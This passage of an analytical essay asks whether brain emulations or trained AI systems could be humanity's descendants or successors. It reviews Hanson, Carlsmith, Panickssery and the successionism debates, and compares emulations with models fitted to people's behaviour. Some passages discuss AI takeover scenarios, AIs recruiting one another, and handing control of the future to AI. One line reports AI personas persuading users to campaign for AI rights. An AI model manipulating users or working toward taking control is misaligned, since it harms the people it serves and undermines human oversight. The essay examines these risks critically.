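An emulation inherits far more than a learned AI does, but only from the person who was scanned and perhaps from those close to them. One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias asked how people would feel if a single family of another ethnicity and culture were to become the ancestors of everyone on Earth. The reader meant this as an objection to AI descendants, but it applies at least as well to emulations, because employers might copy only a few hundred people. Everyone else would be no closer to those emulations than to any talented stranger. A language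 model inherits much less from each person, but it inherits from a very large number of people.

Hanson's criterion about harm to other descendants matters most in practice. Someone who expects a learned AI system to kill everyone can accept his whole theory of descent and still oppose building it, because it would destroy all their other descendants. Hanson does not expect this. In 2023 he called it a mere logical possibility, and said that developers test AI agents too closely for a murderous one to appear without warning. His position therefore depends largely on his optimism about how AIs will behave, and people who fear AI mostly disagree with him about that.

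### Whose lineage?

Several of Hanson's readers objected that evolutionary biologists almost always use "descendant" for biological offspring. Hanson answers that he is using it as a technical term from a more general theory. Both uses are legitimate, but the choice between them affects his claim about evolutionary mistakes, because a practice can help one lineage and harm another.

The blog On Memetics makes this point in more detail, arguing that a person carries many independent lines of inheritance, each with its own generations. DNA is one, ideas passed from person to person (memes) are another, and gut bacteria are a third. The blog argues that by Hanson's definition, the bacteria you excrete are your descendants too. Machines would inherit people's memes but, unless someone went to a lot of trouble, none of their DNA. The blog describes people's resistance to replacement by machines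 as one lineage competing with another, which is ordinary evolutionary behaviour.

The blogger also thinks this competition is already under way. Time and money spent on learning and spreading ideas can't go to raising children, and people now get most of their ideas from strangers instead of relatives. Such an idea can spread even if the people who hold it have no children, much as a virus can spread while harming its hosts. On Memetics blames this for the fall in birth rates. If that is right, a culture could flourish in machines after the people who created it had died out, and it would be strange to tell those people that evolution had favored them.

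Another reader asked whether natural selection favours a habit, found in some members of a species, of adopting and raising infants chosen at random from the whole population. It doesn't if the habit is genetic. If a fraction p of the population carries genes for adopting, a randomly chosen infant also carries them with probability p. Raising it therefore does nothing to make the genes more common, and it uses resources the adopters could have given their own young. Selection instead favours care for offspring who are likely to share the carer's genes, and this kind of selection produced parental love.

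Adoption can spread without any genetic relationship if adopters can teach the habit, because every adopted infant may then grow up to adopt. Celibate religious orders have lasted for centuries by recruiting and teaching. So Hanson is right that a culture of building and caring for AIs could spread by selection, but people's instinct to cherish their children evolved for a different reason.

Even if Hanson is right about the biology, that does not settle what anyone should care about. One reader of his post on descendants argued that instinct and tradition have led many people to care about having human descendants, and that stretching the word to cover AIs does not transfer that care to them. People use contraception without feeling that it is wrong to go against natural selection. Hanson anticipated this reply. In a passage that readers quoted from another of his Overcoming Bias posts,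 he allows that someone might ignore what evolution favors and ask what is morally right, but adds that few moral analysts would endorse raw fear of others whose only "crime" is that they might someday be different. This is an ethical argument, which his theory of descent does not support.

### Inheriting a culture without the mind that made it

Hanson lists eleven things that people are passing on to AIs. Markets, law and democracy are institutions, and an agent that felt nothing could trade, obey laws and count votes. Awe, laughter and love, however, depend on how a mind works.

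When a child inherits a culture, the child already has the kind of brain that produced it. A story about a lost dog moves a four-year-old who has missed somebody. A language model learns from such stories without having that kind of brain. Training may have given it something that plays a similar role, but writing well about grief is weak evidence that it feels grief, just as describing back pain well is weak evidence that it feels back pain.

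Hanson writes that we are giving AIs tendencies to "express and value" the things on his list. Chatbots plainly express them, but whether they value them is disputed. One reader asked Hanson how he knew that AIs would inherit humour or love, and whether he would support them only if they did. Another wrote that AIs "think but not like we do" and might as well be alien invaders. The alien comparison is too strong, because systems trained on human writing share far more with people than an alien would, but the reader is right that they don't think as we do.

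Hanson would probably not see it as a great loss. He expects AIs to inherit our behaviours, and often to have bodies like ours, without the DNA that encodes them in us, and he calls DNA encoding "a temporary choice". People who think our behaviour and institutions are worth passing on can agree with him, but those who care more about the experience behind them have a reason to prefer emulations, because an emulation inherits both the culture and a working model of the mind that absorbed it. By Hanson's own criterion of shared features, an emulation is a much closer descendant than a learned AI system, though the difference is one of degree.

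### Does fear of AI "other" the AIs?

Hanson thinks the main reason people disagree about AI risk is that some of them "other" the AIs more, treating them as outsiders to hate and control. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge as an argument:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
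2. AIs are no worse than future humans in either respect.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

Carlsmith first defends some kinds of fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, Bob is different from you, and you may reasonably try to stop him from getting power. Any ethics must also treat some things as outsiders, or it could not explain why people may eat apples but not babies, or own laptops but not slaves. Yudkowsky and others who share his worries are generally happy to care about the welfare of a conscious machine, so the usual fear of AI is not a prejudice against silicon. Hanson therefore needs the claim that AIs will be no worse than future humans. He argues that AIs will be more like us than people fear, and that future humans will be less like us than people assume.

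He expects AIs to be like us because companies will design them to fit jobs and social roles that humans have shaped, and because laws and social pressure will constrain them as they constrain people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. A system can fit into the human economy without having values much like ours, as the earlier discussion of good behaviour in tests suggests. Laws against murder protect people partly because someone can enforce them, and they might stop working if AIs held most of the hard power.

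A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks he left out part of the charge, which is that stories of AI takeover often treat all AIs as a single group with a single purpose. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't see themselves as a side. An AI recruiting others for a takeover would also risk exposure each time it approached one. Another commenter doubts that this would help much unless many of the AIs were on our side.

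Carlsmith takes the argument about future humans more seriously. Hanson notes that human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he attributes this mainly to competition, chance and technological change instead of careful reflection. Even without AI, people ten generations from now might have values that would appal us. If so, we condemn machines for a difference in values that we tolerate in our own descendants.

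Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by us if they had time to think. But suppose Hanson is right, and our descendants' world would be worthless by our standards even after we had fully reflected. Then anyone who wants the future to be good has a reason to exert more control over future people's values, not a reason to relax about AIs.

Hanson objects to such control because it sounds like brainwashing or lobotomy. Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to fill the world with paperclips. You divert it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

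Carlsmith also rejects the argument that we should be glad the Greeks did not make us more Greek. Nearly everyone is glad they were not replaced by someone with other values, so a future population devoted to maximising suffering would be glad that we had not interfered. He asks instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they had not made us more like them. If Aristotle came to see that slavery was wrong, he would be relieved that he had not locked it in. But Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he denies that reason did much to change values. He seems to hold both that the Greeks would be horrified by us after reflection and that we should copy their restraint.

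Carlsmith still feels uneasy about deciding what other minds will value, and thinks people who work on AI safety should too. He adds in a footnote that real AI training is not like pressing a button that creates a finished mind, and that training raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. The difference matters for emulations too. Choosing whom to scan is like diverting the boulder, since those not chosen lose only an opportunity. Editing an emulation afterwards changes someone with a past and a point of view. A learned AI system is harder to classify. Nobody is there when its connection strengths are random, but by the later rounds of training there may be something with aims of its own, and nobody can say when that happens.

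### Preferring one's own kind

"Successionism" is the view that people should welcome superior AIs as humanity's replacement. Nina Panickssery rejects it in *Why I am not a successionist*, comparing a preference for humans to a preference for one's own family. She would not let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She more or less accepts the label of in-group partiality and sees nothing wrong with it.

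Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the one before, endorses the next, and is not replaced at any particular moment, roughly as we evolved from apes. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, the llamas become clever and morally good, and they peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be better than the chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees have still been replaced. One of Hanson's readers had asked him whether super-intelligent llamas bred by people would be our descendants. By his definition they would be, at least to the extent that they picked up our ways.

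Her argument leaves room for emulations. She imagines that someone uploads her and her family and runs their lives, and the evolution of their line, at enormous speed. The descendants then come out and repopulate the world. If the software had no faults and the uploads lived lives as real as ours, she writes, "perhaps this would be fine". Every generation in between would have to live full lives, because she values her children for themselves and not as a means to grandchildren.

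This is a better reason than shared values for treating emulations and learned AI systems differently. Anyone who accepts emulations because their values are close enough to ours has to say how close is enough, and Carlsmith showed how hard that is. Partiality needs no such threshold, since people can favor a brother even if they find his politics appalling. But relying on partiality makes the questions about consciousness and identity more urgent. If emulations feel nothing, they do not live lives as real as ours. If scanning kills the person scanned, her family would be dead and others would have their memories, which is much less like the gradual descent she accepts. A generic emulation like Bradley and Saad's Emma would not be any particular person's relative.

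Commenters pressed her on whether a hardwired preference justifies anything. One said he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Another replied that we can keep the harmless instincts, those that don't sabotage our other goals. The first answered that preferring humans is not always harmless, since a world full of humans might leave no room for conscious AIs who could also be happy. Partiality towards family has the same limits, since parents may spend their money on their own children but may not let them take the neighbours' house.

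Panickssery relies on most people sharing her preference, much as parents who each prefer their own children can agree that parents should be free to do so. She does not claim that it binds people who lack it. A widely shared preference is a reasonable basis for opposing a decision that would affect everyone, but it could change, because affection doesn't always follow descent. The commenter who suppresses his aggression said he would want to meet any proposed successor first, and to feel the joy he feels watching a child play and learn. He thought people might one day create beings who deserved more love than humans do. If people came to feel that way about a learned AI system, partiality would favour it.

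### Successionism in 2025 and 2026

Some people now make a version of Hanson's argument in earnest. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "worthy successor", held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and might not be its best carrier. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is an extreme form of cultural descent, and it assumes that the human spirit can survive in texts without the people who wrote them.

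Not everyone there wanted the same future. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to change the human species, eventually by uploading minds, and hope to keep some version of humanity going. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has also featured people who disagree about what a worthy successor would be. It summarises Hanson's warning that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably give way to one that can still adapt. In another episode, Carlsmith describes the successor as a wiser civilisation in which AI helps people think more clearly instead of replacing them.

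Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), asks why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict is painful. An ideology that makes the builders heroes and the outcome desirable relieves the pain, so Kulveit expects people to keep assembling one from ideas already in circulation. He lists among these the idea that AIs are our children, quoting Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

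One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar essay about why people believe in AI risk. The criticism is fair as far as the explanation goes, because a belief can be both comforting and true. Kulveit says he isn't trying to refute successionism in the main text, though he thinks it is false and dangerous, and he gives some direct arguments against it in an appendix. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He also argues that people are far from the limits of their own wisdom and should become wiser before deciding on any handover. He warns that some AI personas have already persuaded users to become attached to them and campaign for AI rights. This is a problem for anyone who would accept a successor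 once people had come to love it, because people can come to love something that doesn't deserve it.

Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term "AI successionism" obscures a disagreement. Successionists want AIs built from scratch to displace us. Many others in Silicon Valley object to that but want "posthumans" who are transformed versions of people, some of them uploaded. Torres cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised after death. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that emulations "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations".

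The same division separates emulations from learned AI systems, but Torres thinks it makes little difference to biological humans. In Torres's view, posthumans of either kind would run the world and have no use for a species that took up resources they wanted, so plans for coexistence are implausible. But emulations would remember being human and might have living parents and children, which gives them a reason to keep biological people around that a machine built from scratch may lack. Caplan, however, expected such ties to weaken quickly in a society that ran so fast.

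Elon Musk's remarks show how attitudes have changed. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (Arena Magazine, *The Silicon Man*). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a boot loader. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took this as support for replacing humanity. Musk still has concerns about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

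Observers disagree about how common successionism is. Samuel says it is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks it is not popular even in San Francisco, though she has overheard people there say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed. Samuel was reporting from a gathering of enthusiasts and Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks, so neither is in a good position to judge how many people hold the view.

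Teslo finds another view, "handoverism", far more common among people who build AI. It holds that humanity should survive but entrust its future to a benevolent AI. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this view, and adds that it is extremely unpopular with the general public. Amodei has denied wanting a handover, but Williams doubts him. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but says that the companies have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

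After a handover, learned AI systems would be humanity's successors, but nobody would have to regard them as descendants. They would be guardians of the kind Dearnaley wants. Defending this arrangement doesn't require Hanson's theory of descent, and Panickssery's partiality does not clearly rule it out, since her family could go on living and having children under an AI's protection. Teslo objects that people would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. The same objection would apply to a government of emulations, unless biological people had a vote in it or regarded the emulations as their own people.

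## Where would the line fall between an emulation and a trained network?

Emulations and learned AI systems are ends of a scale, and engineers could in principle build a mind at almost any point between them. Anyone who would welcome an emulation but not a language model as a descendant therefore has to say which difference between them matters. The cases below start with the most detailed possible copy of one woman, Ruth, and move away from her brain one step at a time.

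| | What engineers copy or train on | Ruth's private memories | Reason to expect experience | In new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular emulation | Every cell, including its proteins and signalling chemicals | All of them | Strongest, for a functionalist | Reacts as Ruth would, even to drugs or illness |
| Neuron-level emulation | Every neuron and synapse, with fitted equations in place of the chemistry | Nearly all, if the synapse strengths are right | Strong, if neurons are the level that matters | May go wrong when the brain's chemistry changes |
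| Patched emulation | The same, but with trained networks in place of some regions | Any stored in those regions may go | Unclear for whatever those regions contributed | May go wrong when a region receives unfamiliar signals |
| Activity-trained network | Recordings of Ruth's whole brain at work | Those she recalled during recording | Weaker, since its parts do not match parts of her brain | Reliable only near what the recordings cover |
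| Imitation of Ruth | Her words and actions | Those she told or showed someone | Weaker still, since nothing comes from inside her head | Falls back on what similar people would do |
| General language model | Everyone's text | None, unless she published them | No particular person's experience to carry over | Depends on its text and later training |

One number, k, describes most of this scale. It is the number of neurons in the largest part of Ruth's brain that engineers imitate only from outside, by reproducing the outputs it gives for each input. In a neuron-level emulation k is 1, because the equations reproduce what each cell does but not everything inside it. In a patched emulation k could be anywhere from a million to tens of billions. When k is 86 billion, the engineers treat the whole brain as one part. Its inputs are what Ruth sees, hears and feels, and its outputs are her speech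 and movements, so the engineers are imitating her behaviour. No value of k between 1 and 86 billion stands out as the point where emulation stops.

The activity-trained network does not fit on this line, because its training data come from inside the brain but its parts do not. Zanichelli and colleagues rate a model's likeness to a brain on seven separate dimensions, including wiring, cell types and plasticity. The fruit fly model described earlier would rank near the top for wiring, which is copied from a real brain, and at the bottom for plasticity, because it cannot learn.

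### What recordings leave open

Every case below the molecular emulation depends on fitting a model to data. Suppose a part of Ruth's brain turns an input x into an output f(x), and engineers train a network g to imitate it. They adjust g until its average error over the recordings is as small as possible:

error = average of (g(x) − f(x))², over the recorded inputs x

An input that nobody recorded adds nothing to this average, so a network with zero error could still respond to it in any way. Trained networks usually work well on inputs close to their training data, but the most important events in a person's life, such as a birth or a betrayal, seldom resemble the inputs recorded during a week in a laboratory.

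The formula also leaves out the brain's internal state, which affects its response as much as the input does. Two systems can differ internally and still match on every recording.

### Molecules and neurons

Neurons can produce the same behaviour in different ways, which biologists call degeneracy. For example, two neurons might fire at the same rate because each has a net inward current of 2 units, but the first has 10 units flowing in and 8 flowing out, while the second has 3 in and 1 out. If a drug halves the inward current, the first neuron's net current drops to −3 and it stops firing, while the second's drops to +0.5 and it keeps firing. An engineer who had recorded only their firing rates before the drug could not have told them apart.

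*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes this problem in networks with fixed wiring. Neurons with very different internal parameters can behave alike in isolation but react unpredictably to the same disturbance. A neuron-level emulation of Ruth might therefore have her memories and manner on an ordinary day, but respond to a sedative or a fever differently than she would.

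Using a brain's real wiring narrows down how a model might work inside but doesn't fully determine it. *FlyHack* (2026) tested flyvis, a trained model of the fly's visual system that uses the real wiring map. The set of parts sufficient to preserve a result differed between trained versions of the model, and also depended on how the researcher represented the circuit. Engineers who trained several models on Ruth's wiring might likewise get models that fitted equally well but worked differently inside.

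Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. They want researchers to switch chosen neurons on and off and measure the effects. This is possible in worms and flies but would be very hard on a large scale in a living person.

### Trained replacements for brain regions

A patched emulation copies most of Ruth's brain neuron by neuron but uses a trained network for, say, her cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Nobody has built one, and the nearest evidence comes from small artificial networks. *Pursuit of biomarkers of brain diseases* (2025) describes two recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, that learned the same task. Each worked with its own readout, the layer that turns activity into an answer. When the researchers connected the first network to the second one's readout, the first network could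 no longer do the task properly.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found that networks trained on the same task with the same objective could develop different internal structures, depending on their starting values. A replacement region therefore has to do the original region's job and also send the signals that the rest of Ruth's brain relies on.

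Engineers could train a network to match the region's recorded output neuron by neuron, but they would still face the problem of unrecorded inputs. A living region also keeps learning, and its neighbours adjust to it, so a replacement that learned by different rules could fit well at first and badly a year later.

How much Ruth would lose depends on which region is replaced. She might lose far more of her past if a network replaced her hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, than if one replaced her cerebellum. Chalmers's argument that experience survives gradual replacement strictly covers only parts that each do exactly what a neuron did. A trained region may contain nothing that corresponds to the neurons it replaced, so Ruth could lose whatever they contributed to her experience and still behave the same way. The question could become practical if emulations made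 such replacements themselves to save money, which a later section considers.

### Networks trained on brain activity

Researchers already train networks to predict brain activity, though not yet for a whole brain cell by cell. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's TRIBE v2. Existing AI models turn video, sound and text into numbers, and TRIBE v2 learns to turn those numbers into a predicted brain scan. The researchers used over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people who watched videos, listened to stories or took part in experiments. They trained the model on 25 of these people, who each had many hours of scans, and tested it on the other 695.

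TRIBE v2 predicted a new group's average response better than most members' own scans did. In the clearest dataset, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice the median member's. It was less accurate for individuals. Further training on up to an hour of one person's data improved its predictions, making them two to four times better than those of a simple linear model trained on that person alone. This is a poor start for copying Ruth, because most of what the network has learned comes from other people.

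d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the brain as a passive observer. It could forecast how Ruth's brain would respond to a film, but it has no way to get up and leave the cinema.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos from about 66,000 individual neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice. They then froze the network's core and fitted only its outer parts to new mice. The adapted models passed a set level of accuracy with less than 30 minutes of data per mouse, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour.

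The adapted models also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, although their training had included only natural videos, so a fitted model can generalize somewhat beyond that data. The models could predict neurons' anatomical types and, in related work, their connections, which suggests that fitting a model to neural activity recovers some facts about the brain's structure.

The evidence on process is weaker. The mouse model covers only vision, and its core is built from standard machine-learning components rather than simulated mouse neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) treats both models as useful complements to mechanistic models. Neither model directly explains how receptors, wiring and the balance between excitation and inhibition generate the activity it predicts.

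Memories would be a problem even for a much better network. If Ruth never thought about her grandmother's kitchen during the recordings, they would probably contain little trace of it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the longest recordings in any species are at least a hundred to a thousand times shorter than the animal's life.

### Imitations built from what people say

Engineers can already build a rough imitation of one person from that person's own account. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each person's information and asked it to answer as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the model's accuracy on the General Social Survey, a widely used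 American survey, when it was not shown the answers it had to predict.

| Basis for the answer | Share of answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Adding the person's own information closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographics and the consistency of the person's own answers. But the general model supplied much of the accuracy. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, the interview-based score fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

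Richer information did not help predict choices in economic games with real money, though what people said about themselves was a useful guide to their other opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the imitations' average error in the games was 0.29 with all the information and 0.27 with demographics alone. People who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built imitations from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their imitations the same 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes. If a person answered 5 on a 7-point scale and the imitation answered 6, the accuracy was 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The imitations averaged 0.748, statistically no different from the 0.746 scored by imitations built from demographics alone. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation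 between people's answers and their imitations' averaged only 0.20, so the imitations were poor at showing how one person differs from another.

Peng's team tested an earlier generation of AI on many kinds of question, including reactions to material nobody had seen before, while Park's survey asked about subjects close to those of the interviews. Park and colleagues also checked whether their best imitations were individual. Each imitation agreed with its own person 73% of the time and with a generic imitation 64% of the time, so better data and models seem to capture something personal. Both teams still found that the imitations made more rational choices than people.

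Neither study is evidence that a trained network uses a process like a person's. The same network produced all 1,052 of Park's main imitations, and only the text in the prompt changed from one to the next.

### Predicting people and behaving like them

A general language model doesn't copy any particular person, but further training can bring it closer to people in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They kept a tenth of the participants in each experiment out of training and tested the model on those people's choices. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. These are geometric means, equivalent to average −log p scores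 of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56, where p is the probability given to the person's choice.

Centaur also did better than Llama on tasks outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning. In another test, 94 people had chosen between options while in a brain scanner, and Centaur's internal activity predicted their scans better than Llama's did. This is weak evidence that Centaur's process resembles the human one. The researchers had to fit a formula to predict the scans from Centaur's activity, and TRIBE v2 shows that the internal activity of AI models never trained on human choices can also predict scans once researchers fit a network to connect the two.

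When Nature published the work in 2025, the lead institute, Helmholtz Munich, titled its announcement *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, which overstates the evidence. Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds swap halfway through. Suppose Ruth chooses left 55 times, notices that it now pays off less often, and then chooses right 45 times. A rule that always repeats her previous choice predicts 98 of her last 99 choices correctly, but only because it is given her actual previous choice each time. If the rule runs on its own, it repeats its first choice for ever.

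Errors also accumulate when a model runs on its own. If each step has an independent 1% chance of departing from what Ruth would do, the chance of 100 steps without a departure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each departure can lead to situations that her recordings never covered.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur both predict choices and make its own. In the task with the swap, it predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less than Llama when making its own, and in some runs it never adapted. The comparison choices came from a simple learning model rather than people, so this test is less direct than the other two. In the horizon task, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more turns left, but Centaur's own choices did not show this effect. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test it was not trained on.

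Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur make its own choices in the horizon task, and found that it earned and explored about as much as people did. Both results may be right, because the teams measured different things. A model could match how much people explore overall but not how their exploring changes with the number of turns left.

Other critics object that Centaur contains no theory of how people think. In one task, participants choose between two spaceships, which usually fly to different planets, and look for treasure where they land. If a ship takes an unusual route and they find treasure, a person acting from habit picks the same ship again, while a planner picks the other ship, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. People do some of both, and so does Centaur. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for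 planning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and expects it would fit almost any data with regular patterns, human or not.

The objection is right that good predictions don't reveal a mechanism, but it doesn't show that Centaur lacks one. Nobody designed a planning step into it, but training may have produced one, as it produced most of what language models can do. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

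Centaur may be useful even if it works quite differently from a person. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories of human choice from experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. Such theories could generalise to real people.

### Which step matters?

Emulations and trained networks can differ even without a sharp boundary between them, just as children differ from adults although no single day turns a child into an adult. Someone who accepts emulations as successors but rejects learned AI systems still has to say which property is lost along the scale from one to the other. It might be a mechanism copied from a brain, origin in one person, or experience.

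Copied mechanism has the best practical justification. An emulation that reaches decisions by the same steps as Ruth should keep doing so in circumstances that nobody recorded, whereas the only reason to trust an imitation is that it fits past data. But even a neuron-level model replaces the chemistry of each cell with fitted equations, so supporters of copied mechanism cannot object to fitted parts as such. They have to say how large k can be, and why.

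One answer is that each fitted part must be too small to contain a whole memory, habit or feeling. This would allow fitted models of single neurons but not of large regions, with a wide grey area in between. The limit could change if experiments showed that trained replacements for regions of a mouse's brain kept working through drugs, injury and years of learning, since there would then be less reason to insist on copying every neuron.

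Dearnaley draws the line by origin. In *3. Uploading*, he allows that an upload might be a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained on people in general and then adjusted to one individual. He thinks the technical details matter little if the likeness is good enough, and his rule of one vote for each original person would still apply. The rule is a sensible way to allocate votes, since nobody gains influence by making copies.

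Origin is a poor test of likeness, though. Emma, whom Bradley and Saad imagine as an average of thousands of brain scans, is far more like a human mind than a photograph is, even though the photograph comes from one person and she does not. Origin is also a matter of degree. An imitation of Ruth comes partly from her and partly from everyone who wrote the general model's training text, and Park's results suggest that a large part of its accuracy would carry over to a stranger with similar demographics.

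Conscious experience probably matters most morally, but nobody can observe where on the scale it stops. It also separates the two ends only for functionalists, as the earlier comparison of emulations and learned AI systems showed. A functionalist who follows Chalmers would be confident about the neuron-level emulation, unsure about the patched one, and could say little about the rest. Their main evidence would be how much of the brain's organisation the engineers copied.

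Copying the mechanisms of Ruth's brain therefore gives us a reason to expect her behaviour in new situations and, for functionalists, is a sign of her experience. This doesn't give an exact line, but it places an imitation of Ruth much closer to a general language model than to an emulation, however much the imitation sounds like her.

### Emulations as an anchor for AI welfare

*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, uses emulations to judge how people should treat language models. Its argument, which assumes functionalism, is that people deserve moral consideration because of their mental states. An emulation reproduces the computations that produce those states, so it deserves consideration too, and tormenting it would be wrong. Since an emulation has no living tissue, living tissue cannot be a requirement. The remaining question is which of the emulation's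 morally relevant features a language model shares.

The post concentrates on valence, the capacity for states to feel good or bad. Psychologists map emotions along dimensions such as pleasant to unpleasant and calm to excited, which places fear near anger and far from contentment. The post cites research showing that language models represent emotions in a similar arrangement, which affects what they write. When researchers steered a model towards blaming others instead of itself, its output shifted from guilt to anger. The post treats this structure as necessary for moral consideration, but not as proof of experience.

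The post also uses emulations to rule out other requirements for moral consideration. Tormenting one emulation after another for a few minutes each would be wrong even though no victim suffers for long, so a mind does not need a continuous life to deserve consideration. The post also rejects the need for a body, arguing that pain matters only through the mental state it causes. It leaves more open whether a mind must have preferences or a sense of itself.

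One objection is that a network that learns to predict writing about emotions needs a map of them whether or not it feels anything. The post replies that human emotions exist because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people feel them anyway. This shows that a structure's purpose does not settle whether it involves feeling. But a psychologist's printed chart of emotions has the same arrangement and feels nothing, so the arrangement alone is weak evidence of feeling.

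As one commenter noted, the post also assumes, without showing, that the arrangement is necessary, and a creature with differently organised emotions might be able to suffer too. Another commenter imagined beings with rich experience but no good or bad feelings, and doubted that it would be right to kill five of them to save one human.

The argument is also much weaker when extended from an emulation to a language model. Functionalists are confident about an emulation because it keeps the whole organisation of a brain, so they have only a little of that confidence in a system that shares one feature of that organisation. The emulation case is more useful for ruling out the view that silicon itself disqualifies a mind. It may also be a less fixed reference point than it seems. A commenter observed that an emulation would learn that its simulated pain protects no real body, and might come to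 see its own moral standing differently from the person it copied.

Dearnaley, commenting on the same post, would treat the two kinds of mind differently because of their motives. An emulation behaves as humans evolved to, so people who treat it well can expect cooperation in return, at least until it becomes vastly more intelligent than they are. A fully aligned AI, as he describes it, would want nothing for itself, including moral consideration. His argument gives people a reason to respect emulations, but it doesn't settle the question of welfare, because an AI could suffer without wanting help.

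One commenter asked whether the emotions of "sideloads", imitations of a person made by prompting a large language model, are only role-play. On the post's criterion, an imitation of Ruth would have much the same claim to real emotions as the general model that produces it, because the model had its map of emotions before anyone typed in her interview.

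## What happens to a population of minds that can be copied and must compete?

At first, an accurate emulation would think like a person. How the population changed after that would depend on who decided whom to copy and how many times. Hanson's *The Age of Em* is the most detailed attempt to work this out. He assumes that engineers can scan brains and run emulations cheaply, that governments do little to regulate copying, and that the copied minds can be tweaked only in limited ways.

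That last assumption separates selection from editing, which the next section covers. Even without editing, a population of emulations could end up very unlike humanity, because employers might make a billion copies of one person and none of most others.

### Why wages would fall

In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For the past few centuries output has grown faster than population, partly because a baby takes about twenty years to become a worker. A copy of an emulation would start with its source's skills, so employers could add workers as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

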